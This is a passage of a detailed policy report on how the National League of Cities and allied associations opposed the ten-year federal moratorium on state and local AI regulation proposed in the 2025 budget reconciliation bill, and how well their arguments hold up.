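# The National League of Cities and the 2025 Federal Moratorium on State and Local AI Regulation

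## What would the moratorium have done, and why did it concern cities?

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, with a provision that would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing most laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The National League of Cities (NLC), which lobbies the federal government for American cities, towns and villages, asked Congress to remove this moratorium. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1 (Matsui, 2025). President Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4, which the law firm Proskauer noted left states and localities free to keep regulating AI.

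The National League of Cities (NLC) is nonpartisan and more than a century old. On its *Who We Are* page, it claims the support of more than 2,700 cities. NLC also speaks for towns that belong only to their state's municipal league. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, counted over 1,600 direct members in 2020 and another 18,000 communities represented through the state leagues. Together, those counts are probably the source of the usual figure of more than 19,000, which is a fair measure of NLC's reach but not of how many town councils have a view on AI.

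Two other associations work alongside NLC and are easy to confuse with it. The National Association of Counties (NACo) represents counties, the larger units that most states are divided into, which often contain several cities. The US Conference of Mayors is closer to NLC, but it is made up of mayors, while NLC's officers have included council members from Louisville and Tempe. All three associations signed the June 2025 letter to the Senate (Chase, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) through their chief executives.

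### Preemption and the budget route

Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law. Usually Congress writes its own rules on a subject, and these replace the states' rules. The moratorium would have removed state and local rules without putting federal ones in their place. Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the idea as a fallback for a Congress that had not agreed on an AI law. The moratorium's supporters often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access for an initial three years.

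According to Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills in 2025, and Republicans in Congress and the AI industry feared that making companies follow a patchwork of state laws would hurt American innovation and competitiveness. Some Democrats were sympathetic. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed one of the broadest state AI laws, favored a pause of two to four years while Congress worked out a federal framework. The lack of such a framework was also part of NLC's case against preemption. Opposing a later attempt in November 2025, NLC argued in *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025) that local leaders had to keep their authority "particularly in the absence of a comprehensive federal regulatory framework".

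Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because it would need fewer votes in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. In *U.S. Senate passes amended reconciliation bill text*, Hurley, Mellerio and colleagues explained to NACo's members that budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority.

Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on procedure, judges whether the objection is valid. If the presiding officer upholds it, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, which would have required Republicans to win over at least seven Democrats.

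### What the House text barred

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201. Subsection (a) gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan read this pairing as deliberate, in preparation for arguing that conflicting state laws would make it harder for the department to buy AI, which would give the moratorium a budgetary purpose.

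The version of *HR 1* that passed the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred any state or "political subdivision" from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, its own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". A political subdivision is a unit of government created under state law, such as a city or county, so the ban would have bound cities directly, whatever their state legislatures did.

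The moratorium would have let city councils pass AI ordinances but not enforce them until 2035. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew the same distinction in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* and added that states were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. Some accounts from the time, including Conduit Street's *US House Passes 10-Year Ban on State and Local AI Laws* (2025), written for Maryland's counties, described a ban on passing laws too. That overstates the text, though the practical difference is small.

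The moratorium defined both AI systems and automated decision systems broadly. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process that produces a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output to replace or materially influence a human decision. Ordinary statistical modeling qualified, so the moratorium could cover software that few people would call AI.

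Against this breadth the bill set four exceptions:

- The first covered laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, to ease its deployment or operation, or to streamline procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement in a way that helps adoption.
- The second concerned generally applicable laws. A law could not place a substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or taxes, for instance) unless federal law imposed it, or unless it came from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
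- Fees and bonds were acceptable if they were reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for systems that do comparable work.
- Any provision remained enforceable to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty.

The bill joins the first three exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all of them: it had to exist mainly to facilitate AI, put no special requirement on AI, and charge no special fee. Only the criminal exception, which follows an "or", applies by itself. Summaries tend to present all the exceptions as alternatives. Zweifel-Keegan, working from the first draft, thought the clause was designed to spare every technology-neutral law, including civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and that may well have been the intention. It is also possible that a law that never singles out AI does not "regulate" AI and needs no exception. But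 a company challenging a city ordinance in court could have argued for the literal reading.

Cities stood to lose rules they already had. Cantwell's list of laws that the moratorium would block includes bans on rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis. New York City also has a law on AI in hiring. Local governments buy AI too, and *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking*, an explainer by Dowdall and Conover for NACo, warned that the moratorium would limit what counties could demand through procurement.

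The National Conference of State Legislatures also told the House committee in May 2025 that the ban would jeopardize local zoning decisions about data centers, in a letter that the Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* quotes at length. The bill never uses the phrase "data center". The Center, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, bases its argument that the bill would cover data centers largely on the words "hardware" and "utility" in the definition of an AI system and on the mention of zoning among the exceptions.

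### From committee to House passage

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on May 11, according to the timeline in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The committee's markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill, began on May 13 and ran overnight for more than 26 hours. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, but it failed 24–29. The Republican majority then approved the text on May 14, by a vote of 29–24 according to Inside Global Tech. During the session, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the $500 million, the budgetary argument Zweifel-Keegan had anticipated.

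The wording changed before the full House voted. The text reported from committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* (2025), applied the ban to any law "regulating" AI, with no reference to interstate commerce and no exception for criminal penalties. The final House version added both. The earlier draft also listed laws that removed obstacles and laws that streamlined procedures as separate exceptions joined by "and", which, read literally, would have required a law to do both. The final version made these two alternatives but left the other "and"s in place.

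These changes reached the House floor in a replacement text for the whole bill. Under the rule in the House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-113*, the House treated that text as already adopted and allowed no floor amendments, so members could not vote on the moratorium separately. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the full package, which also covered taxes, Medicaid and much else, passed by 215 to 214.

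### The Senate's condition on broadband money

On June 5 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program of grants to states and territories for expanding internet access. Cruz's text made funding conditional on a ten-year pause in AI regulation.

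The Senate replaced the House's direct ban with a condition on funds, and reporters disagreed about whether the moratorium had survived. Roll Call published *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) on the same day that MLex published *Cruz releases reconciliation text with 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025). Both descriptions were defensible. A direct ban makes a local ordinance unenforceable regardless of what anyone in the state wants, whereas a condition on funds leaves the ordinance in force and makes the state decide whether keeping it is worth losing the grant. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) expected the practical effects to be similar, and noted that the Senate version had lost the exception for criminal laws.

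BEAD grants go to states, but the pause required as a condition of funding also covered local rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). One city's ordinance could therefore have put its whole state's grant at risk, giving the state a strong reason to make the city drop it.

Published figures for the money at risk range from $500 million to $42.45 billion. The confusion arises partly because both chambers' bills included $500 million, but for different purposes. In the House bill, the money was for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, so no state stood to lose any of it. In the Senate bill, it was new grant money. Roll Call described the June 5 condition as applying only to that new money, as did Proskauer's later summary.

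Under the June 5 version, states appear to have risked their existing BEAD grants as well as a share of the new $500 million. The provision, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding*, amended the statute that governs BEAD as a whole. MLex summarized Cruz's plan as giving states no BEAD funds unless they paused enforcement. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) identified a clause that let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, grants it had already awarded to a state that did not comply. The department had by then committed the full $42.45 billion, and states had spent some of it.

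On June 21 the parliamentarian found that the provision could stay in the bill under the Byrd Rule. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* attributed the significant changes since the House vote to the need to satisfy that rule. After the ruling, opponents could no longer hope to have the moratorium removed on procedural grounds, which would have been easiest, and needed a majority of senators to vote it out.

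Cruz revised the text again in late June. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by June 25 he was calling the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", and denying that it put existing BEAD grants at risk. By his account, a state that didn't want any of the new $500 million would lose nothing. Cantwell disagreed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), she responded to revised language from Cruz that month by objecting that it "continues to hold $42 billion in BEAD funding hostage".

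NACo's staff found two relevant provisions in the Senate bill, one tying compliance to BEAD funding and another binding anyone who took a share of the $500 million. Dowdall and Conover noted that the second applied to subgrantees as well as grantees, so a county or city that received some of the money through its state would also have had to observe the moratorium. Senators Cruz and Cantwell never agreed on how much BEAD funding was at stake. On June 30, while the Senate was voting on amendments, Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cantwell warned all $42.45 billion could still depend on compliance and that Cruz still denied it.

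## What did the National League of Cities ask Congress to do, and with whom?

NLC is known to have asked Congress in writing twice to remove the moratorium, both times after the House had passed the budget bill. Its letter of June 6, 2025 addressed the whole bill, with AI as one of several subjects. The joint letter of June 26, which NLC signed with five other associations, dealt only with AI.

### Before the House vote

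The National League of Cities (NLC) already had a general principle that applied to the moratorium. Its *Federal Advocacy 2025 Action Agenda* (2025) lists "Safeguard Local Authority" as one of three core principles, under which NLC opposes federal over-regulation and defends local leaders' power to decide for their own communities. In its *Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025), dated March 14, NLC had also given the White House its views on how federal AI policy could help economic growth and government innovation while supporting local governments.

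On April 14, Clarence Anthony, chief executive of the National League of Cities, wrote to the four party leaders in Congress about the budget bill (National League of Cities, 2025). They were Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries in the House, and John Thune and Chuck Schumer in the Senate. He first asked them to keep the federal tax exemption for municipal bonds, which lets cities borrow at lower interest rates because investors pay no federal income tax on the interest. He also asked Congress to protect money that agencies had already awarded to local governments, avoid deep cuts to Medicaid, and raise the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. He did not mention AI, but the House committee did not release the moratorium until almost four weeks later.

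NLC's silence in May is harder to explain. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents the legislatures of the states and territories, wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee while the provision was still before it. NCSL publicized the letter on May 14 in *NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Legislation* (2025). The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run state governments' technology, also objected at the committee stage, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

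By May 21, NCSL, NASCIO, the Council of State Governments, 40 state attorneys general and an association of securities regulators had all urged congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, Tabin (2025) told a Vermont House committee in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*. Tabin named no association of cities or counties. NCSL had a head start because its staff could act on an AI resolution that its members had unanimously approved the previous August.

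NLC had leaders of the state municipal leagues lobbying on Capitol Hill that same week, on May 21 and 22. The National League of Cities' *Local Voices, National Impact* (2025) describes their meetings in some detail. They talked to congressional staff about clean energy credits, municipal bonds, transportation grants, disaster aid and cities' liability for PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals found in water supplies. The account does not mention AI or the two committees that handled the moratorium, House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. A summary of a two-day event leaves things out, and someone may well have raised AI informally. But NLC's first known statement on the moratorium dates from May 29, a week after the House vote.

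That statement was a neutral briefing for local officials. In *What Local Leaders Need to Know About the Energy and Commerce Provisions*, Berndt, Martinez-Ruckman and Panettieri (2025) described the moratorium and its exceptions without opposing it. They wrote that local governments had "generally not sought to directly regulate artificial intelligence". They thought it unclear whether the moratorium would stop a city from restricting the AI tools its own departments used. They asked readers to tell Congress about their clean energy programs.

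Michael Wallace, another of NLC's legislative directors, was just as neutral four days later. His *10 Things for City Leaders to Know About "H.R. 1"* (Wallace, 2025) listed AI eighth, between food aid and mass transit, and gave it two sentences, the second of which was about the exceptions.

### The June 6 letter

On June 6, the National League of Cities (2025) sent a letter to Thune and Schumer, with copies to every senator. It welcomed several parts of the House bill but asked the Senate to restore the clean energy tax credits that local governments can claim as cash payments, stop the bill from clawing back grants already awarded to them, eliminate the moratorium, and limit the cuts to Medicaid. Anthony was the only signatory.

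The case against the moratorium took three sentences:

- The moratorium intruded on state and local authority and could interfere with "procurement, governance, and basic operation" of local government.
- Without a comprehensive federal AI law, it would also leave local governments less able to protect themselves and their residents.
- It had no direct connection to the federal budget, so the Senate should remove it to avoid breaking the Byrd Rule.

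Berndt and colleagues had left the first of these as an open question eight days earlier. It was now NLC's leading objection, though Anthony kept the word "potentially". Leading with it was sensible because NLC's own staff had just written that cities mostly did not regulate AI. A town with no AI ordinance and no plans for one still buys software and has to decide how its employees may use it.

The letter was slightly out of date when NLC sent it. The day before, Cruz had released his Senate text, which replaced the direct ban with a condition on BEAD broadband funding. Anthony objected only to the House version and did not mention BEAD. The Byrd Rule argument lasted another two weeks, until the parliamentarian ruled on June 21.

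NLC waited ten days to publicize the letter. Its June 16 press post (National League of Cities, 2025) listed the four requests and added statements from NLC's two leaders. Steve Patterson, NLC's president and the mayor of Athens, Ohio, talked about municipal bonds and the solar panels and geothermal energy at his city's fire station. Anthony talked about federal grants and Medicaid. Neither mentioned AI, so the post addressed the moratorium only in the list of requests.

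### The joint letter

The letter of June 26 was about AI and nothing else. Six associations signed it:

| Association | Whom it represents |
| --- | --- |
| National Association of Counties (NACo) | County governments |
| National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) | The officials who run state governments' technology |
| Council of State Governments | State officials from all three branches of government |
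| US Conference of Mayors | Mayors |
| International City/County Management Association (ICMA) | The professional managers who run many cities and counties day to day |
| National League of Cities (NLC) | Cities, towns and villages |

Two of the six, NASCIO and the Council of State Governments, had opposed the moratorium since May. It is not clear who organized the letter. Matthew Chase of NACo signed first, but that may not mean NACo organized it. NASCIO wrote in a notice that it had "joined with other state and local associations".

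The letter NASCIO (2025) posted shows that the associations wrote to the same four leaders as NLC had in April and copied every member of both chambers. Including the House made practical sense because, as Wallace had reminded city leaders, the House would have to vote on the bill again if the Senate changed it.

The associations asked Congress to remove the moratorium from the bill. They also opposed making any federal funds conditional on compliance with it, and they urged Congress to oppose any future attempt to preempt state and local AI policy. On June 6, NLC had asked only for the moratorium's removal.

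NLC updated its position to address the Senate bill by objecting to funding conditions. The six argued that tying money to the moratorium would penalize communities, "particularly rural and underserved areas", that depend on technology funding for better internet access and related services such as telemedicine and distance learning. Local governments also had a direct stake because of the condition on subgrantees that Dowdall and Conover had noticed.

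The request about future preemption was the bigger step. On June 6, NLC had based part of its case on the absence of a comprehensive federal law, which left open whether it would oppose preemption if Congress passed one. The joint letter's signatories opposed "any future attempts" at preemption, which, read literally, includes preemption accompanied by federal rules. They may not have meant to go so far. They also complained of the "likely absence of federal statutes", and with the Senate about to vote, they were probably thinking of another moratorium rather than a full federal AI law. NCSL's position was more exact. Tabin had told the Vermont committee that federal law should set a strong baseline and leave states free to add their own protections.

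The joint letter leaves out some of the arguments NLC made on June 6. It contains no Byrd Rule argument, which would have been pointless five days after the parliamentarian's ruling. It also omits the point about procurement and the running of local government, or at least reduces it to general language about "essential tools" for managing risk.

The associations tried to reassure Congress about local government. They said they were enthusiastic about AI and listed areas where their members already used it, including traffic systems, permitting and public safety. They wrote that state and local authorities had been "highly measured and selective" in regulating new technology, which looks like a reply to the industry's complaint about a patchwork of conflicting laws. Like some press accounts, they described the moratorium as a ban on enacting AI policy as well as enforcing it.

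The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) was not among the six. Its officers had written to all senators on their own two days earlier, according to its *NCSL Urges Senate to Oppose AI Moratorium* (2025), and they too rejected both the moratorium and the condition on BEAD funds. NCSL gave no reason for writing separately. The simplest explanation is that it was continuing the campaign it had been running on its own since mid-May. A quarrel seems unlikely, because the requests were so similar and because NCSL and NLC both signed NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* in December 2025.

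### How much priority NLC gave the issue

NLC consistently put municipal bonds first. They led its list of requests in April, Wallace called the tax exemption NLC's "top policy priority" for the bill, and Anthony told the Senate that keeping it was the most important thing the House had done for local governments. In the April letter, NLC said tax-exempt bonds had financed more than three-quarters of the nation's infrastructure. Losing the exemption would therefore have cost cities money almost everywhere.

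The best evidence that AI ranked well below this is a long guide to the Senate bill that NLC published for its members on June 26, the day of the joint letter. *What City Leaders Need to Know About the Senate's Budget Reconciliation Bill* (Moreno, Martinez-Ruckman and Berndt, 2025) never mentions AI. It covers the bill by committee, but includes only five committees and omits Commerce, whose part of the bill contained the moratorium. It reports the parliamentarian's rulings on Medicaid, food aid, grant programs and public lands, but not the one on AI. NLC supplied suggested tweets on Medicaid and clean energy for readers who wanted to lobby their senators. A council member who relied on the guide would not have learned that the bill still contained a moratorium or that NLC had just signed a letter against it.

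The requests NLC chose to include are better evidence of its priorities than the order in which it listed them. Medicaid came last of the four requests on June 6, but NLC plainly cared about it, since it had signed a separate joint letter on the subject and was asking members to tweet about it. Wallace's ten points had included the shift of food aid costs to the states and the loss of a guaranteed share of new highway revenue for mass transit. NLC did not ask the Senate to fix either of those on June 6, but it did ask for the removal of the moratorium. Between June 2 and June 6, AI went from a neutral item in a briefing to one of four formal requests on a bill that touched nearly every part of city finance.

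NLC did much less to involve its members on the AI moratorium than on the clean energy credits. For the credits, it could point Congress to a letter from 175 local elected officials, and it gave city leaders an online form for writing to their own delegations. No similar NLC publication on AI has come to light. NLC did make a real request on the moratorium, but its Washington office made it on members' behalf, mostly without asking them to do anything about it.

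Other opponents were more visible. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* opens with a quotation from NCSL. Its sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quotes 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. Neither list includes NLC or any other association of local governments, but the committee presented both lists as samples and may have compiled them before the joint letter existed.

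### Lobbying disclosures

Searches turn up no federal lobbying disclosures for 2025 from NLC or from a firm working for it. Such filings normally help to establish how much effort an organization put into an issue. Without them, there is no dollar figure to report and no official list of the issues on which NLC lobbied that year.

A likely reason is that the Lobbying Disclosure Act, as reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, does not count a communication as a "lobbying contact" if a public official makes it in an official capacity. The Act's definition of a public official includes employees of "an organization of State or local elected or appointed officials". NLC's members are cities rather than individual officials, but city officials lead it, so its staff would probably qualify. In that case, Anthony's letters to the Senate would not have been lobbying contacts under the Act,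 even though they were lobbying in the ordinary sense. It is unknown whether NLC relies on this exception.

The exception would not obviously protect an outside firm, because the firm's lobbyists are not NLC employees. Such firms have filed disclosures for NLC before. ProPublica's *Lobbying by National League of Cities* lists 15 lobbyists on one engagement, including former congressman Edward Royce. None of the bills they reported is about AI; they include the 2021 pandemic relief and infrastructure laws and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. ProPublica also records an earlier engagement involving two other former representatives, Kendrick Meek and Ander Crenshaw. The lack of a 2025 filing is some evidence that NLC did not hire such a firm to fight the moratorium, but it is very little evidence of how much time NLC's own staff spent fighting it.

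## Do the arguments about municipal authority hold?

Against the House text, NLC's objection about local authority was sound, and its complaint about the missing federal law was sound with some qualification. The Byrd Rule argument worked against the House version but mostly failed against the Senate's. The arguments about rural broadband and cities' willingness to use AI rest on predictions that nobody could test, because the moratorium never took effect.

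### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium made their case most concisely in a June 9, 2025 letter to the Senate's two leaders, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). Six national business associations and well over 100 state and local chambers of commerce signed it. They wrote that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and they predicted that a growing patchwork of rules would limit AI development and use.

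The signatories also expected people in states that had chosen not to regulate AI to get restricted products, because companies want to sell one national product and would build it to satisfy the states that do regulate. They argued that small businesses would suffer most because they can't afford to keep up with conflicting rules. The letter cited a Chamber report in which 25% of small business owners said legal or compliance worries kept them from using AI tools. A moratorium, the signatories argued, would give Congress time to consider national rules and adopt them "as necessary".

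The spillover argument is the best of these because it explains why one state's AI law matters to other states. But it is in tension with the patchwork argument, since a company that builds a single product to the strictest standard follows one strict rule rather than fifty different ones.

The bill count is accurate but is a poor measure of how many rules companies face. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* also found over 1,000 state bills, and the most common theme, with 223 bills, was government's own use of AI. States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Cities contributed little to the total. The Chamber's letter gives no example of two conflicting city rules, though in principle 19,000 municipalities could produce a much worse patchwork than 50 states.

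In reply, Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argued that other consumer industries, including cars, toys, food and drugs, manage with local regulation. The comparison is only partly sound, because federal standards for drugs and medical devices override differing state requirements. The Chamber's Sean Heather, as reported by IAPP, said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, but the European Union had already passed an AI law for all of them. Both comparisons support national rules better than they support a moratorium without any.

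### Procurement and internal governance

NLC told the Senate that the moratorium could limit cities' ability to buy technology and run their own operations. One objection is that the bill made an exception for procurement. Wallace had told NLC's own members on June 2 that the bill had "carve-outs" for laws that help governments use AI in permitting and procurement.

The exception was narrower than that description suggests. In the House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), it covers laws that streamline procurement "in a manner that facilitates the adoption" of AI. It would have covered a city that shortened its bidding process for AI products, but not one that required a privacy review before each purchase, since the review slows adoption.

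Cantwell read the moratorium as blocking rules on how governments buy and use commercial AI, but apparently not rules on AI they develop themselves. One of her examples was a 2024 Maryland law that forbids state agencies to buy AI systems that don't meet its requirements. Local governments buy most of their AI from vendors, so the freedom to set rules for systems they develop themselves would have helped them little. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had reason to read it broadly. Zweifel-Keegan, who was more neutral, called the intended effect on states' internal AI rules "less clear".

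A rule on training data shows how much would have depended on drafting. In November 2023 NLC's members adopted a resolution, the National League of Cities' *Local Principles for the Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It called for vendors to tell their clients where the training data for AI tools came from, and whether they used cities' own data for further training. Cities had practical reasons to want this. The GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* traces that network of public agencies to 2023, when San José was asking companies about privacy and data use in their products. Suppose a city made disclosure compulsory. It could do so in several ways:

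- **An ordinance covering every AI vendor that does business in the city.** This puts a documentation requirement on AI alone, so the city could not have enforced it. California's training-data law is on Cantwell's list of laws that would fall.
- **A purchasing rule that binds only the city's own departments.** Here the answer is unclear. The city could argue that one standard disclosure form speeds up buying. If each exception stood alone, that might be enough. If the "and" between them meant that a law had to satisfy them all, the rule would fail, because it still demands documentation.
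- **A rule that all software vendors disclose their data sources.** This looks neutral, but conventional software has no training data, so in practice the rule would weigh mainly on AI vendors.
- **A term negotiated in a single contract.** This was probably safe, since a contract is not obviously a "law or regulation".

Even specialists could not have advised the city with confidence about the neutral-looking rule. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that no one knows how a court would treat laws that disproportionately burden AI but were not aimed at it.

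A city could therefore have kept asking vendors about their data, but it might have lost the power to require its departments to do so. NLC's "potentially" was about right for procurement. The moratorium would have intruded more clearly on cities' regulation of private conduct. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) opens with Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. None of the moratorium's exceptions would obviously have saved that ordinance.

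### Residents without a federal law

NLC's second argument was that, without a comprehensive federal AI law, the moratorium would leave cities less able to protect residents. This concern predated the moratorium. In its 2023 resolution, NLC asked Congress for a national framework that included standards against bias, safety testing before public release, and disclosure of AI-generated material. It also insisted that local governments keep the authority to decide how far to adopt AI in "municipal operations", including by prohibiting some technologies locally. The moratorium offered no federal framework and weakened local control. However, NLC claimed less authority for cities in 2023 than it did in the joint letter, since control over a city's own operations is narrower than freedom from all federal preemption of AI rules.

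The best reply came from Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued that the moratorium would leave no "regulatory vacuum", because laws on civil rights, deceptive practices and defective products apply to AI as they do to anything else. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". They also noted that Congress limited state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes in the 1990s without replacing them with a federal regime.

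This reply is right about the supporters' intentions. Representative Obernolte likewise said that states would be free to apply consumer protection laws that didn't target AI. The reply is weaker as a reading of the House text, because "and" joined the exceptions. Frazier and Thierer's better answer was that courts might presume against preemption where the text was ambiguous.

One of their examples shows how hard it would have been to write a law that the moratorium would not have blocked. They advised states worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen their general anti-discrimination laws "for all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems too, so the new lending rule would also have had to apply to human loan officers or paper scorecards. A court would then have had to accept these as comparable "systems".

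New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is the clearest test. It requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have the tools independently audited for bias. Under the House text:

1. The city is a political subdivision, and the law regulates software that produces scores or recommendations to influence hiring. That makes the software an automated decision system. Vendors sell such tools across state lines, so the interstate commerce condition would rarely have helped the city.
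2. The law's main purpose is to protect job applicants, not to ease the use of AI.
3. An audit is a substantive requirement. No federal law imposes it, and the city does not demand the same audit of human interviewers.
4. The penalties are civil, so the exception for criminal penalties does not apply.

Under the moratorium, New York could not have enforced the law for ten years, even if meeting one exception were enough. If a law were exempt under the fee exception simply because it charged employers no fee, almost any AI regulation would have been exempt and the moratorium would have had little effect.

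A rejected applicant could still have sued under federal or local discrimination law, but would have lost the audit, which may be the only sign that a tool treats some groups worse than others. General laws mostly provide a remedy after harm, and only if someone notices it. NLC's claim that residents would be left unprotected was too strong, but they would have lost protection that existing law does not easily replace.

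The moratorium's text barred only the enforcement of local AI laws, although the joint letter said it also barred their enactment. New York City could therefore at least have kept Local Law 144 on the books, ready to enforce when the ban expired.

Later drafts dealt with some of these problems. A late-June revision let a law qualify for an exception either by being a general law or by easing AI deployment, according to Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium*. The last compromise added a new problem. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that it spared only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and many protective laws burden AI by design. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a narrower draft bill. It would bar state laws aimed at the development of AI models but let states regulate how people use AI, according to the Miami Herald's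 *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. A law like New York's would probably survive this bill.

### The link to the budget

NLC's Byrd Rule argument was strong against the House bill. The Commerce Department could have spent its $500 million on computer systems whether or not New York audited hiring software. Supporters of the moratorium answered that a uniform national market would bring growth and therefore tax revenue, but one could claim that kind of budgetary effect for nearly any economic policy.

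In his Senate text, Cruz answered the objection by making the moratorium a condition of a federal grant, so that compliance would help determine where the money went. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws can be a valid "term or condition" of a grant. Cruz's answer is procedural, and it doesn't make regulating hiring software a budget matter in any ordinary sense.

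Even so, Arnold and Bullock of the legal research group LawAI found two flaws that the parliamentarian did not appear to have ruled on. First, the text most likely applied to existing BEAD money as well as new money, as Cantwell maintained. Second, companies could probably have enforced the moratorium in court. A company facing a city's AI ordinance could have asked a federal judge to block it, or raised the moratorium as a defense if the city sued. Companies are not parties to a grant between the Commerce Department and a state, so giving them enforceable rights is hard to describe as a condition of that grant.

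Amendments could have fixed both flaws, but they were still in the bill on the afternoon of June 30, and NLC raised neither in its June letters. The second would have mattered a good deal to cities, because a state might not have been able to avoid the moratorium by giving up money.

### Broadband money and rural places

The joint letter's argument about rural and underserved areas concerned who would be harmed if a state lost BEAD money because it regulated AI. Those harmed would be the people waiting for a broadband connection, who may have had no say in the AI rule.

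If Cruz was right that the condition applied only to new money, the harm was small. Arnold and Bullock thought a court would probably read the text differently, though they were not certain, and under their reading states could have lost grants they were already counting on.

However, most states facing a loss on that scale would probably have accepted the moratorium. Rural areas would then have kept their money, but local governments would have lost authority. The six associations were right that somebody would lose, but it was more likely to be cities with AI ordinances than villages without broadband.

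### Cities' willingness to use AI

In November 2025, while fighting an attempt to put preemption in a defense bill, the National League of Cities warned that preemption would have a "chilling effect" on communities' willingness to pilot AI in government services. This argument does not appear in the June letters.

The reasoning is plausible, since a city manager may be more willing to try a tool if the city can set rules for its use and stop it when something goes wrong. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued more generally that clear rules build public trust and encourage adoption.

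But the moratorium would not have forced any city to buy AI or keep using it. The Chamber's survey figure suggests instead that legal worries are a reason for not adopting AI, although it concerns small businesses and comes from an interested party. This is the weakest of NLC's arguments. It may be correct, but it needs evidence from cities about why they do or don't adopt AI.

### The constitutional position

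NLC called the moratorium an intrusion but did not claim that it was unconstitutional. Others did, mainly under the anti-commandeering doctrine. Under this doctrine, which rests on the Tenth Amendment, Congress can override state law but cannot order states to govern in a particular way. Hung traces the doctrine through two Supreme Court cases from the 1990s. In *New York v. United States*, the Court held that Congress could not make states take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to follow a federal disposal scheme. In *Printz v. United States*, it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to prohibitions by holding that Congress could not forbid states to authorize sports betting.

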